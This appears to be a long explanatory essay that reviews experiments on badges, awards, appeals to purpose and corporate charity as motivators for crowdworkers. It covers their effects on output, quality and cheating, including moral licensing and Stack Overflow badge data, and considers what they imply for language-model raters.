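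The difference may be partly due to the comparison groups. The malaria workers either had a charitable employer or knew that they were working for a company's profit. In the cell-marking experiment, the comparison group was given no explanation, and some people supplied their own. One worker wrote that he or she had assumed the "objects" were cells, which made the job fairly interesting. The contrast between groups was therefore weaker than the researchers intended. There was also little room for improvement on the looser measure, because workers without context already marked nine cells in ten within five pixels. And since a gain of up to 4 points lies within the margin of error, the two results may not conflict. An appeal to purpose may well make raters a little more careful, but there is stronger evidence that it makes them do more work.

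### Asking raters to think about other raters

In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 social and financial schemes among online workers analysing the content of a website. The questions called for some interpretation, so the task was closer to judging a chatbot's answer than marking cells is. Most of the schemes had only weak effects on quality. Accuracy improved when workers had to think about how their peers would answer, with money at stake.

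One scheme of this type was the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method devised by the psychologist Drazen Prelec. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each possible answer. An answer then scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share / predicted share).

Suppose strangers label a picture of a golden retriever. If 30% type "retriever" when people had predicted 20%, that answer scores ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If 70% type "dog" when people had predicted 80%, that answer scores about −0.13. The method also rewards accurate predictions. Unlike a plain reward for agreement, it does not automatically favour the obvious answer.

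Workers on a short online task probably didn't reason through the logarithms. A simpler explanation is that predicting other people's answers made them reread the question and think about what it meant. The successful schemes combined prediction with payment, so the experiment can't separate their effects and gives little support to the idea that a social prompt alone will make raters more accurate.

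Some inaccuracy has nothing to do with motivation, and offering a badge will not make a rater accurate if they do not understand the guidelines. *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies* describes a later and much larger comparison, with 34 interventions and 68,000 annotations. Selecting workers for relevant abilities and training them to code text worked well, and could improve accuracy beyond what the Bayesian truth serum achieved.

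### Awards for the best worker

In *Getting More Work for Nothing?*, Kosfeld and Neckermann (2011) hired students to work on a database for an international non-governmental organisation. Some could win a congratulatory card for the best performance. The card had no monetary value, but offering it raised performance by about 12% on average.

In a later experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues, an award helped only the students who thought their work pointless. The students came to a research centre in Hangzhou for a two-hour job at a fixed wage of 50 yuan, about $8. They typed in answers from paper questionnaires of 151 questions each. The assistant left the room and the students could browse the internet, so they could easily slack off.

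The assistant told half of the students that researchers were waiting for the data. The other half learned that somebody had already entered the data but one researcher insisted on having it done again, and the assistant's manner suggested that she saw no point in repeating the work. Within each half, some students received only the wage, some also earned 1 yuan per questionnaire, and some could win a smiley button, which the assistant would give to the group's most productive member in front of everyone.

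| Questions entered, on average | Work seems pointless | Work seems important |
|---|---|---|
| Wage only | 1,598 | 1,844 |
| Wage and 1 yuan per questionnaire | 1,736 | 1,941 |
| Wage and chance of a button | 1,889 | 1,853 |

Among the students with pointless work, the button cost almost nothing and raised output about twice as much as the piece rate did. The piece rate raised output by 9% and cost the centre about 11 yuan per student, or over a fifth of the wage, because 1,736 questions make between 11 and 12 questionnaires of 151 questions each.

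The comparison between pointless and important work probably overstates what an ordinary appeal to purpose can do, because few employers tell people that their work is useless. Part of the gap of 246 questions may exist because the assistant's attitude discouraged the students given pointless work, not because purpose motivated the others. The experiment had no neutral group to test this. The cell-marking experiment did, and there telling people the purpose of the work increased output, while warning them that their work would be discarded hardly changed it. This suggests that purpose does motivate people, though the jobs were different enough to leave some doubt.

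The button rewarded rank as well as expressing thanks, because only one student in each group could win it. But a taste for competition does not seem to be the whole explanation, since the button did not work on students who thought the data important. Image motivation fits that result better, though in the published version, Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) say only that purpose and recognition "may" work through the same channel. That caution seems right, because the condition with pointless work and a button had just 47 students, in perhaps eight sessions, and the researchers did not measure how students saw themselves.

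Quality did not differ between the groups, but there was little bad work in any of them. Two thirds of the students made errors in fewer than 1% of their entries, and 97% made them in fewer than 5%. People can speed up when copying answers from paper to screen without making many mistakes, but that may not be true when they choose the better of two long chatbot answers.

Both experiments announced the award beforehand. *Employee Recognition and Performance* (Bradler, Dur and colleagues, 2013) tested unexpected recognition instead. The researchers hired more than 300 people for three hours of data entry and, after two hours, publicly recognized workers in some randomly chosen groups. Output then rose, most of all in groups where only the best performers had received recognition. The increase came mainly from workers who had not received it. They may have taken the recognition as a sign of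 how much work was normal and tried to catch up.

An unannounced award is difficult to game because people don't know about it while they are earning it, but the surprise works only once. If a company thanks its fastest raters every Friday, raters will learn within a few weeks that speed earns thanks.

### Awards for volunteers

Wikipedia's editors are unpaid but can thank one another with small pictures called barnstars. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, gave barnstars to a random selection of editors from the most productive 1%. The recipients then did 60% more work than similar editors who got nothing. They were also six times as likely to receive further barnstars from other people. Those later awards may have caused some of the extra work or resulted from it.

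Gallus (2015), in *Fostering Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, studied a different problem on the same site: many people stop editing. She gave symbolic awards at random, so winners had been no more active beforehand than those who missed out. The awards were only pictures on a web page and could not help anyone's career, but more of the winners stayed active. The effect on newcomers lasted for the four quarters after the award, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's database of trials.

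Gallus argues that the award changed how recipients saw themselves, as well as helping their reputation. A newcomer who receives one has some reason to think "I am a Wikipedian now". That would help explain why the effect lasted, since a person's self-image does not disappear when others stop paying attention.

Neither result shows that the editing got better, because they measure only whether editors stayed active and how many edits they made. On Wikipedia, other editors can correct poor contributions, so a project that gains people may improve even if their early work is uneven. But a rater's mistaken preference label usually goes into a dataset where no reader will find and fix it. An organiser who used the idea with volunteer raters would also have to check their accuracy.

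The effects also can't be assumed to be the same size for crowdworkers. Barnstars went to people who had already chosen to give a great deal of time to Wikipedia and knew what the symbol meant. A crowdworker who receives a digital star from an unfamiliar company may have preferred a bonus.

### Points, levels and leaderboards

In *Improving Paid Microtasks through Gamification and Adaptive Furtherance Incentives* (2015), Feyisetan, Simperl and colleagues turned image labelling into a game called Wordsmith, with points, badges, nine levels, an hourly leaderboard and a display of what other players were doing. They recruited workers on the platform CrowdFlower and sent some to the game and others to an ordinary labelling form.

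In the first experiment, everyone earned 2 cents for labelling one image with two keywords. The 600 workers with the ordinary form labelled only that one. The 423 players labelled 32 images each on average, 31 of them unpaid, and a few labelled all 200 in the collection.

Comparing 32 images with one is unfair because the ordinary form did not let workers continue after their single image, so nobody knows how many would have. Feyisetan and colleagues accept that this makes the difference in volume impossible to measure. The 423 players may also have been keener than the average recruit, if less interested workers dropped out when they saw an external website. The experiment does show that plenty of paid workers will do unpaid work if it is presented as a game. Organisers may see this as a saving, though it may also be seen as a way to avoid paying people.

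Quality also seemed to improve. Players agreed with one another more often than workers using the ordinary form (38% against 6%), and a higher share of their keywords matched those in an existing collection (53% against 43%). But the game gave bonus points for words that matched known labels, so players had a reason to type what earlier players had typed. A list of forbidden common words, which grew as players advanced, made this harder.

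A second experiment used 2,200 images, required 11 of them and paid 10 cents. In two versions of the game, players who tried to leave saw a message offering them something for staying. One version chose the offer at random, and the other used a statistical model to pick the offer most likely to work.

| | Ordinary form | Game | Game with random offers | Game with chosen offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
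| Workers | 600 | 514 | 543 | 454 |
| Images per worker | 11 (fixed) | 27 | 33 | 30 |
| Keywords per worker | 22 | 70 | 87 | 84 |
| Agreement between workers | 6.3% | 10.9% | 10.2% | 9.9% |
| Match with existing labels | 48.4% | 45.0% | 41.2% | 47.1% |

Here the game's advantage in quality mostly disappeared. Agreement was a little higher in the game, but all three versions matched existing labels slightly less well than the ordinary form did. Feyisetan and colleagues attribute the weaker scores to the larger set of images. That could explain why scores fell after the first experiment, but not why the game did worse than a form that used the same images. The game seems to have produced much more work of about the same quality.

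The messages to departing players compared money directly with status. A player might be offered 5 cents, a special badge, a jump up the leaderboard, a new level, faster points or the chance to see other players' keywords. When the offer was chosen at random, a third of the players offered money (16 of 48) stayed for at least one more image, as did a third of those offered a badge (11 of 33). The chance to see other players' keywords did about as well (23 of 62). The numbers are too small to rank the offers, but the badge clearly had some appeal compared with a few cents.

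Feyisetan and colleagues report that using a model to choose offers, instead of choosing them at random, raised the share of players who stayed from 27% to 77%. This is less impressive given that output was 30 images per worker with the model and 33 with random offers. A player counted as having stayed after labeling just one more image. Among players who tried to leave after 11 images and were offered 5 cents, 4 of 17 stayed in the random version and 75 of 85 in the model version. Both groups got the same offer at the same point, so better targeting can't explain this difference, and the groups must have differed in some other way.

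Wordsmith combined so many rewards that the effect of rank alone can't be isolated, but Iwan Barankay tested rank by itself. According to Chandler and Kapelner's description of the design, he posted identical image-labelling jobs on Mechanical Turk and told only some workers their rank, to see who would return for more work. The workers who knew their rank were less likely to return. Their pay didn't depend on rank, so all they lost by learning it was a flattering view of their performance. A leaderboard that shows only the top five, as Wordsmith's did, spares the other workers from learning their exact rank.

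### An award for turning up on time

These short jobs gave people little chance to study the rules and find a way round them, but a longer-running award for good attendance at an industrial laundry company gave workers more opportunity. Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016; earlier version titled *The Dirty Laundry of Employee Award Programs*, 2013) compared records from the one plant that introduced the award with those from the company's other four.

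Workers at that plant became more punctual, but only while they were still eligible for the award. Once they had arrived late and lost eligibility for the period, the improvement disappeared. Some workers also called in sick when they would otherwise have been late, because a sick day kept them eligible and a late arrival did not. An absence is surely worse for the laundry than a ten-minute delay, but the award encouraged it, and workers didn't have to falsify a time sheet to benefit. A rater who loses a monthly accuracy badge in the first week is in much the same position as a worker who has lost eligibility, with no badge to work for in the remaining three weeks.

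The award also affected work that it did not cover. Productivity fell by 6–8% among employees who had already had perfect attendance or had been highly productive. The researchers think that these people resented a prize for something they had always done without one. Overall, they estimate that the programme lowered the plant's productivity by 1.4%, although it would have looked successful from the attendance records alone.

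The company chose which plant got the award rather than assigning it at random, and something else may have changed there at the same time. The evidence for gaming is still fairly strong, because a general change at the plant would not easily explain why the same workers were punctual while eligible and less punctual afterwards. The overall loss of 1.4% is less certain.

Awards can also have positive spillovers. Neckermann, Cueni and Frey (2012), in *Awards at Work*, used call-centre records and found that employees who won an award then did better in a part of the job that the award did not cover. The effect was much larger for a first award than for later ones. This study was not randomised either, and the winners' performance may already have been improving.

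The kind of award probably matters. Gallus and colleagues (2025) distinguish badges that certify a basic standard from those that recognise merit. The laundry's award was for meeting a standard that good workers already met, and everyone knew exactly what the company would count. The call centre honoured voluntary contributions outside the core job, which are harder to reduce to a rule. For raters, a badge for "no missed deadlines" resembles the laundry's award, while thanks for spotting a flaw in the guidelines is closer to the call centre's.

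### When the job lasts longer than an afternoon

Random assignment lets the short experiments reliably measure only the immediate effect of an offer on the people who received it. Even that measurement can be biased if more people drop out of one group than another. Chandler and Kapelner could measure accuracy only for workers who labelled something, and more people left the group told that their labels would be discarded than left the other groups. If those who left would have been careless, as the researchers suspect, the true loss of accuracy was greater than 7 points.

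These jobs also offered no prospect of further work. The Hangzhou students knew that they could not come back, and Mechanical Turk workers could mark cells for the project only once. Contracted raters may work under the same guidelines for months, which gives them time to get used to an award, as the call-centre employees apparently did, and to notice which items get checked. An appeal to purpose is also riskier over such a period, because raters may find out whether it was true. Chandler and Kapelner do not expect their results to carry over easily to long-term employment.

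The tasks also differ from language-model rating because they had correct answers. Researchers could check a marked cell centre to within a pixel and a copied questionnaire answer to within a keystroke, and so tell careful work from careless work. None of these experiments asked people to compare answers from a language model, where two careful raters may disagree. To test a badge or a message of thanks on that kind of work, a company would have to assign it at random for several weeks and hide audit items with settled answers among the ordinary ones. The audits would have to continue after raters had won or lost the badge, because that is when the laundry's workers changed their behaviour.

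## Experiments with moral credit

Workers who hear that their job does good may take more care over it. They may also feel they have earned moral credit and use it to excuse cutting corners. In the cell-marking experiment, a good cause increased output, but the workers had few chances to lie. Other researchers have since designed jobs in which workers could easily cheat and the cheating could be detected.

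### A donation to charity and a chance to cheat

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2017) posed as a firm on Amazon Mechanical Turk and hired people in the United States and India to transcribe old German texts. Each worker received ten scanned images of about 30 words each. Workers got 10% of the wage when they accepted the contract and the rest when they submitted all ten images. They could skip an image by reporting it as illegible, which did not reduce their pay. The researchers had blurred a tenth of the images, so workers sometimes had an honest reason to skip one.

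The researchers counted workers as cheating if they reported a readable image as illegible, or if they accepted the contract but never finished the job. The firm had asked people to accept only if they intended to finish, but the second measure probably still includes some who meant to finish and got bored. Cheating could not damage a worker's rating on the platform, because the researchers approved everyone's submission there before offering the contract.

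The researchers randomly assigned workers to six groups of about 500. Four groups read that the firm gave money to UNICEF's education programmes, and one of these read that it did so on behalf of the workers.

| Wage | Donation as a share of wages | How the firm described it | Cheated in either way | Called a readable image illegible | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | None | | 20.9% | 5.6% | 15.9% |
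| $1.26 | None | | 19.8% | 6.2% | 14.7% |
| $1.20 | 5% | The firm's own | 24.7% | 7.3% | 18.1% |
| $1.20 | 5% | On behalf of the workers | 27.1% | 10.1% | 17.4% |
| $1.20 | 5% | The firm's own, mentioned before workers accepted | 22.6% | 7.6% | 15.8% |
| $0.90 | 40% | The firm's own | 30.0% | 9.7% | 22.0% |

The working paper covers just over 3,000 workers, and its summary reports an increase in cheaters of about 20%. The published version, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), reports an increase of 24% among more than 1,500 workers. The two figures seem to come from different comparisons within the same experiment. At a wage of $1.20, 20.9% of workers cheated when there was no donation, compared with 25.9% in the two groups that learned of the donation after accepting the job, a rise of 24%. These three groups had 1,514 workers in total. Including the group that learned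 of the donation beforehand lowers the rise to about 19%.

The donation probably increased cheating, but the effect could be very small. With the 24% comparison, the working paper's standard errors imply a true increase of between about 0.5 and 9.5 percentage points.

The donation led more people to cheat, but the average cheater cheated on fewer images (6.6 instead of 7.4). Overall, cheating rose by 11%, from 1.54 images per worker to 1.72. Most of the new cheaters falsely reported that images were illegible. The share of workers who left the job unfinished did not change significantly.

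The quality of the transcriptions did not change either, once the researchers accounted for cheating. They measured quality by counting the characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct a text. List and Momeni suggest that careless typing causes people little guilt, so they don't need an excuse for it.

### Less guilt, or a kinder employer

List and Momeni's model explains why a donation could either increase or reduce cheating. With D for the donation, the worker chooses an amount of cheating X to maximise

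W − G(X, D) + B(X) − A(W, D)·X.

W is the wage, B(X) is what the worker gains from cheating, mainly time and effort saved, and G(X, D) is the guilt. A(W, D) is how kind the employer seems, and it makes the worker more reluctant to do the employer harm. The worker keeps cheating until the gain from a little more no longer exceeds the extra guilt plus that reluctance:

∂B/∂X = ∂G/∂X + A.

A donation can ease the guilt, because the worker feels part of a good deed, but it also makes the employer seem kinder. Cheating rises if

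−∂²G/∂X∂D > ∂A/∂D,

which means that the donation reduces the guilt over one more act of cheating by more than it increases the worker's reluctance to harm the employer.

Suppose that B(X) = 10X − X²/2, that each image cheated on causes 5 units of guilt, and that the employer's kindness counts for another 3. The worker then cheats on 10 − 5 − 3 = 2 images. If a donation raises the kindness term to 4 and lowers guilt to 3.5, cheating rises to 2.5 images. If guilt instead falls only to 4.5, cheating drops to 1.5. In this model, feeling like a better person in general doesn't increase cheating unless the next false report also feels less bad.

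Since the model allows either result, an increase in cheating does not confirm it. The wording of the donation provides a more direct test. If workers are using moral credit, a donation made on their behalf should excuse more cheating than one the firm makes for itself. More workers did cheat (27.1% against 24.7%) and make false reports (10.1% against 7.3%) when the donation was made on their behalf, but neither difference is statistically significant, so the evidence for moral licensing is only suggestive. List and Momeni also accept that workers may have expected a charitable firm to be lenient or to check their work less.

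The researchers also compared groups that cost the firm the same total amount per worker. Moving about 5% of the wage to charity raised the share of cheaters by 25%, from 19.8% to 24.7%. Moving 28% raised it by over 50%, to 30.0%. They conclude that an employer who wants to minimise dishonesty should spend the whole budget on wages.

The comparison is weak evidence for licensing, though the advice may still be sound. The wage fell as the donation rose, and no group received $0.90 without a donation. Most of the additional cheating came from unfinished work, while the average number of false reports per worker barely differed between the three groups. Some workers may have left the task unfinished because they thought $0.90 was too little for ten images of German text.

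### The same platform, the opposite result

In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018), a charitable employer made workers more honest. The researchers hired 697 people on Mechanical Turk to make five market-research calls for an eyewear company. They secretly owned all the phone numbers and let every call go to voicemail. Each worker had to read out a unique extension number, so the researchers knew who had left each message. Workers could lie by reporting calls they had not made, or by inventing survey answers for a bonus of 25 cents each. More than 60% lied at least once.

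Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold. Others read that customers got a second pair free. The charitable message reduced false reports of calls by 0.65 out of five, about as much as asking workers to sign an honesty pledge (0.54), but did not reduce false claims for bonuses.

Burbano and Chiles suggest that people feel worse about lying to an employer who does good. In their earlier survey of about 200 employees, guilt about lying partly explained answers to a similar hypothetical. But the calls may have a simpler explanation. The script that workers read aloud also included the company's mission, and it may be less embarrassing to leave a stranger a voicemail about children's glasses than about a sales offer. If so, the charitable message made the work more pleasant, which would also explain why false bonus claims did not fall.

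They also criticise the phrase "on behalf of all workers" as unlike the language most companies use. They are right that the firm's own donation, taken alone, did not significantly increase cheating. Another difference between the two experiments may matter. List and Momeni's firm donated a share of its wage bill, so workers could see the donation as partly theirs, whereas customers' purchases paid for the glasses at the eyewear company.

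### Who applies, and for how much

The most favourable evidence comes from hiring. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016), 434 people on Mechanical Turk stated the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute task. A randomly drawn wage then decided who got the work, so nobody gained by misstating their minimum. Those who had read about the employer's donations asked for 14.0 cents on average and the others for 15.8 cents, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance.

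The message had a clearer effect on workers with a perfect approval rating. Without it, they wanted about 7 cents more than other workers, and with it only about 1 cent more. But the group without the message included only about 23 such workers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Burbano ran a second experiment with a start-up company on Elance, a site where freelancers bid for longer jobs. Among the 79 applicants, those who saw no message about social responsibility bid $131 on average, and those who saw one bid $73, or 44% less. After she removed extreme bids and adjusted for differences between applicants, the gap was about $30. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, which may have affected bids too.

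These results may have little to do with moral credit. On Mechanical Turk, the workers who asked for less pay tended to see the donations as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would pay the promised bonus. Even a worker who doesn't care about charity has a reason to prefer such an employer. Burbano also measured only what pay people would accept, not how well they would work for it.

In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) created a firm, advertised to more than 1,100 job seekers, and measured the work. Describing the work as socially oriented raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% higher wage did, and attracted people who were more productive and did better work. The socially oriented description and higher wages also reinforced each other's effects.

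According to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, the firm hired 170 part-time workers to look for things such as broken windows and potholes in street photographs. Among those who had applied to the socially oriented job, women produced more work, while men produced work of higher quality but not more of it. With so few workers divided by message, wage and sex, the difference between men and women could easily be due to chance.

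These workers knew about the cause when they applied, so knowing about it could have affected both who took the job and how they behaved in it. List and Momeni tried to test this by telling one group about the donation before they accepted the contract. But at that wage about 95% of people in every group accepted, so the message could change almost nothing about who took the job. A company could therefore gain from mentioning its good works in a job advertisement and still lose something by repeating the message to people it has already hired.

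The experiments also differed in whether bad work hurt the good cause. Hedblom and colleagues told applicants that the data would benefit underprivileged children, so doing the work badly would also let the children down. List and Momeni's workers could cheat without reducing the donation. Burbano draws a similar distinction between meaning that comes from the task and meaning that comes from the workplace.

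### When the good deed looks like a management technique

In *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* (Cassar and Meier, 2018), about 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk wrote advertising slogans for an Italian pharmaceutical distributor. They earned $1.50 for three slogans, and the company said it would appreciate three more. Some workers were offered a 75-cent bonus, others a 75-cent donation by the company to Doctors Without Borders, and a third group neither. The bonus or donation was guaranteed for some workers and depended on the extra slogans for others.

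| Offer | Change in the share writing more than three slogans, compared with no offer |
|---|---|
| Bonus for three more slogans | +23 percentage points |
| Guaranteed bonus | +9 |
| Donation for three more slogans | −12 |
| Guaranteed donation | −8 |

Cassar and Meier explain this with a model in which people work harder for an employer who seems kind. For a donation that depends on effort, workers stop when

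θ·d′(e) + λ·k·Φ′(e) = C′(e).

In this equation, e is effort, θ is how much the worker cares about the charity, d′(e) is the extra donation from a little more effort, and C′(e) is the burden of that extra effort on the worker. In the middle term, λ is how much the worker cares about returning kindness, k is how kind the employer seems, and Φ′(e) is how much the extra effort does for the employer. Making a donation conditional on extra work makes the employer look calculating, which lowers k. Workers who care about the charity still have the donation as a reason to continue, but when θ is zero, the condition only lowers k.

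The results fit this fairly well. Making the donation conditional lowered the share of workers who wrote extra slogans by 11 points among those who seldom gave or volunteered. The share fell by 5 points among workers overall, but that drop may be due to chance. Half of the workers with a conditional offer were also told that it was cheaper for the company than hiring someone else, and few employers would be so frank. Workers reported their giving and volunteering only after they finished, so the offer might have influenced their answers. The published version, Cassar and Meier (2021), still reports that the harm was greatest when donations were conditional and among people who don't care about the cause.

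Moral licensing does not explain the conditional result well, because a worker who stopped after three slogans had earned no donation to feel good about. Licensing could have contributed to the result when the donation was guaranteed. Some workers may also have resented that the money was going to a charity instead of to them.

Other experiments have found that donations help. In one by Tonin and Vlassopoulos, which Cassar and Meier cite, donations raised productivity by 13%, whether or not they depended on performance. Participants in most of the earlier work knew they were in a study, so they had less reason to suspect an employer's motives. Writing slogans is also more interesting than typing in data, so a good cause may have added less to people's motivation.

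### How well established is moral licensing?

Most experiments on moral licensing have been small. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies, Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. List and Momeni point out that those studies averaged only about 81 participants each.

An experiment with two groups of 40 would detect an effect of that size less than a third of the time. If journals mostly publish the experiments that detect it, which tend to overestimate it, the published average will be too high. Kuper and Bott re-examined this literature in 2019 and concluded that publication bias had inflated the evidence. One statistical correction left a much smaller effect, and another left essentially none. Blanken and colleagues had themselves reported in 2014 that they had failed three times to replicate a well-known result, that people who write about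 their own good qualities then give less to charity.

List and Momeni found an increase in cheating equivalent to about 0.12 standard deviations. An experiment with 81 people would almost always miss an effect that small. Their result is consistent with a weak licensing effect but does not support the larger effects in the early literature.

Some evidence also suggests that a person's own good deeds matter more than an employer's. In Burbano and Chiles's experiment, people who said they volunteered for charities misreported more calls. That fits licensing, although someone who lies about phone calls might also lie about volunteering. In research by Sam Yam and colleagues, described by Chicago Booth, employees whose company pressured them to help colleagues later felt entitled to behave badly, while those who helped because they wanted to did not.

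Evidence at company level is harder to interpret. *Moral Licensing at the Top* (2026) reports that firms polluted about 14% more after their chief executive won a prestigious award, and that the increase was larger when the chief executive received more pay in shares. But awards are not given at random, and a company whose chief executive wins one may be expanding production anyway. Business awards are also a doubtful measure of moral credit, since juries may give them for profits.

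### Raters and staff with a mission

None of these experiments involved employees of AI companies or people who rate language models, so applying the results to either group is inference. The effect could be larger, smaller or even reversed in these groups.

Telling raters that their labels will make AI safer is more like the appeal Hedblom and colleagues used than like a donation, because careless labels would defeat the purpose. This should leave less room for moral licensing. The risk is probably greater when the good doesn't depend on how well raters work, as when a company tells them that it gives to charity or that everyone on the project is protecting the public. Explaining what a wrong label could do may therefore be safer than congratulating raters on how much they have already done.

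If licensing does occur, it is more likely to lead raters to make false statements than to judge poorly. They might claim hours they had not worked, or tick a box to say they had read both answers in full when they had not. List and Momeni's argument about typing suggests that raters who merely skim the answers may feel too little guilt to need an excuse. Audit items would then miss much of the problem, and a company would also have to compare raters' reports with records of their work.

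A company might also use its mission to justify low pay. Burbano's results suggest that some raters would accept this. But Cassar and Meier's results suggest that raters, especially those who never cared much about AI safety, will put in less effort if they come to see the mission as a way to get cheap labour.

Permanent staff, unlike crowdworkers, chose the company and have a reputation to protect there. A public mission probably attracts some able people who care about it, and they may feel a stronger duty to be honest, as Burbano and Chiles would predict. But they may also treat working for a responsible company as a good deed. An engineer who believes the company is the most careful in the industry might find it easier to excuse a shortened safety test, and public pledges could strengthen that belief.

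A company could test this by randomly assigning its raters to three groups. One would read an explanation of what their labels are for, another a message praising the good they have done, and the third neutral information of the same length. Pay would have to be the same in all three groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cheating from 21% to 26%, the company would need more than 1,100 raters in each group, which is more than many rating projects employ.

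## Rating communities that pay in badges and reputation

Most of the experiments with awards and moral credit lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. By contrast, unpaid users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, have judged each other's posts in return for points and badges since 2008. They have had years to study the rules, discuss them on the site's own forum and look for ways around them.

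### What the site rewards

Users earn reputation points mainly when other people vote for their questions and answers. These points unlock privileges, such as seeing how many votes a post has received for and against it (at 1,000 points) and editing other people's posts without approval (at 2,000). Unlike reputation, the badges below depend only on how much a user does.

| Badge | What a user has to do |
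|---|---|
| Civic Duty | Vote 300 times |
| Electorate | Vote on 600 questions, with at least a quarter of all votes going to questions |
| Strunk & White | Edit 80 posts |
| Copy Editor | Edit 500 posts, not counting the user's own |
| Steward | Complete 1,000 reviews in one review queue |

A review queue is a list of posts awaiting judgement. In one such queue, reviewers approve or reject edits that newer users suggested. Voting and reviewing are the activities most like rating a language model's answers, and a careless vote or review counts as much towards a badge as a careful one.

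### A rise before the badge, and a peak that nobody caused

Anderson and colleagues found that voting rises before users earn a badge and quickly falls back afterward. Using the site's records from July 2008 to December 2010, they took everyone who had earned the Electorate or Civic Duty badge and averaged their activity on each of the 60 days before and after the award.

In the days before users earned the Electorate badge, they voted more on questions but less on answers, so some seem to have shifted effort from answers to questions. Most of their other activity stayed steady, which suggests that much of the extra voting was on top of what they already did.

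*The phantom steering effect in Q&A websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) proved that lining up users' activity by the day they earned a badge can produce a peak around that day even if nobody cares about badges.

- A user who ignores badges casts 2 votes on nine days out of ten and 22 votes on the tenth, an average of 4 a day.
- Ten days bring 40 votes, and 22 of them fall on the busy day. The 600th vote therefore has a 55% chance of falling on a busy day, although only 10% of days are busy.
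- A researcher labels the day of the 600th vote day 0 and averages many such users. The average for day 0 is 0.55 × 22 + 0.45 × 2 = 13 votes.
- The days on either side still average 4 votes, so the graph shows activity more than tripling on the day of the award.

More generally, if a user's daily count has mean μ and variance σ², and the threshold is high, the expected count on the award day is

μ + σ²/μ.

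In the example, σ² is 36, which gives 4 + 36/4 = 13. Someone who casts exactly 4 votes every day has zero variance and so produces no peak.

This artefact can't explain everything that Anderson and colleagues found. The proof assumes that days are independent, so it predicts a peak on a single day, but voting rose over a longer period. If busy days come in runs, the artefact would raise voting both before and after the award, but voting dropped quickly afterwards.

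Anderson and colleagues also grouped users by how many votes they had already cast, regardless of date. Users became more likely to cast their next vote on a question as they approached 600 question votes, and less likely to do so after passing 600. Unusually high activity on the day they earned the badge would not easily produce that shift.

### How many users respond

Hoernle and colleagues then estimated how many people really change their behaviour. Their model assumed that each user had a usual level of activity, which could rise before the badge and fall after it. The change could affect how often users were active, how much they did on an active day, both or neither. The table gives the results for the 5,701 users in their data who earned Electorate between January 2017 and April 2019.

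| Change in behaviour | Share of users | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | Voted at the same rate before and after the badge |
| More votes on active days | 19.8% | Voted more before the badge, then mostly carried on at a lower rate |
| More active days and more votes | 13.5% | Voted much more before the badge, then almost stopped |
| Active days only | 3.5% | Voted at a steady low rate, then dropped away |

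The rise in the average therefore came mainly from a third of the users. Hoernle and colleagues studied four badges and four reputation thresholds, and estimated that roughly 30% of users respond to badges and 5% to reputation thresholds. One likely reason for the gap is that users can cast the last ten votes for a badge whenever they like, but have to wait for other people to give them the last ten points of reputation.

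The estimate depends on how the researchers set up the model. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) used an earlier version that let users respond to different degrees, and estimated that about 20% of users responded to the Electorate badge and at least 40% did not. Both versions support the conclusion that many people earn a badge by doing what they would have done anyway.

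Neither version measures every way a badge could matter. The 2022 analysis covers only the ten weeks before and after each badge, so a user who had voted at a slightly higher rate for a year because of Electorate would show no change in that period and would appear not to respond. The data also leave out people who worked towards the badge and gave up.

In a survey of 70 users, 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part in the site, compared with 87% who wanted to increase their knowledge. Most said that the privileges attached to reputation motivated them, although few had visibly sped up as they approached a reputation threshold. Hoernle and colleagues suggest that such rewards may keep people on the site without causing a burst of work. But the respondents had clicked on an advertisement and received a $10 voucher, so they may not be typical.

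### What the records can show about cause

Records like these show which users changed their activity and when, but not what those users would have done without the badge, because Stack Overflow offered its badges to everyone. Users also pursue several rewards at once. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) cites a guideline that badges should be the only incentive in their setting, but Stack Overflow combines them with reputation and privileges. Voting is useful to study partly because it earns the voter no reputation.

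Kuśmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez (2018), in *On the Causal Effect of Badges*, got closer to an experiment by studying three badges that Stack Overflow introduced about two years after it opened. Each rewarded people for doing something for the first time:

- Tag Editor, for editing the description of a tag, which is a label for a topic.
- Promoter, for offering some of one's own reputation as a bounty for an answer to one's own question.
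- Investor, for offering a bounty on someone else's question.

The researchers measured how quickly eligible users took each rewarded action before and after its badge appeared. They repeated the comparison at many dates without a new badge to see how much behaviour normally fluctuated. After the Tag Editor and Investor badges appeared, users began taking the rewarded actions at more than four times the earlier rate. The Promoter badge had no clear effect.

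A badge may make little difference when people already have a good reason to act, as when someone offers a bounty on their own question because they want the answer. The Tag Editor results also fit this explanation. The badge raised the rate of new descriptions about tenfold for the less popular half of tags, but not at all for the most popular 1%. Similarly, in the data-entry experiment in Hangzhou, the award raised output only among students who thought their work was pointless.

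Comparing a badge's launch date with other dates controls for ordinary fluctuations, but Kuśmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez accept that something else may have changed when the badge appeared. Stack Overflow had opened tag descriptions to its users only shortly before it introduced the Tag Editor badge, so some of the increase may have come from people discovering the feature. A few months later, some users found ways to profit from offering bounties, and many others then offered their first, so the site raised the minimum bounty. If this surge in first bounties had happened in the month when the Investor badge appeared, researchers might have attributed it to the badge.

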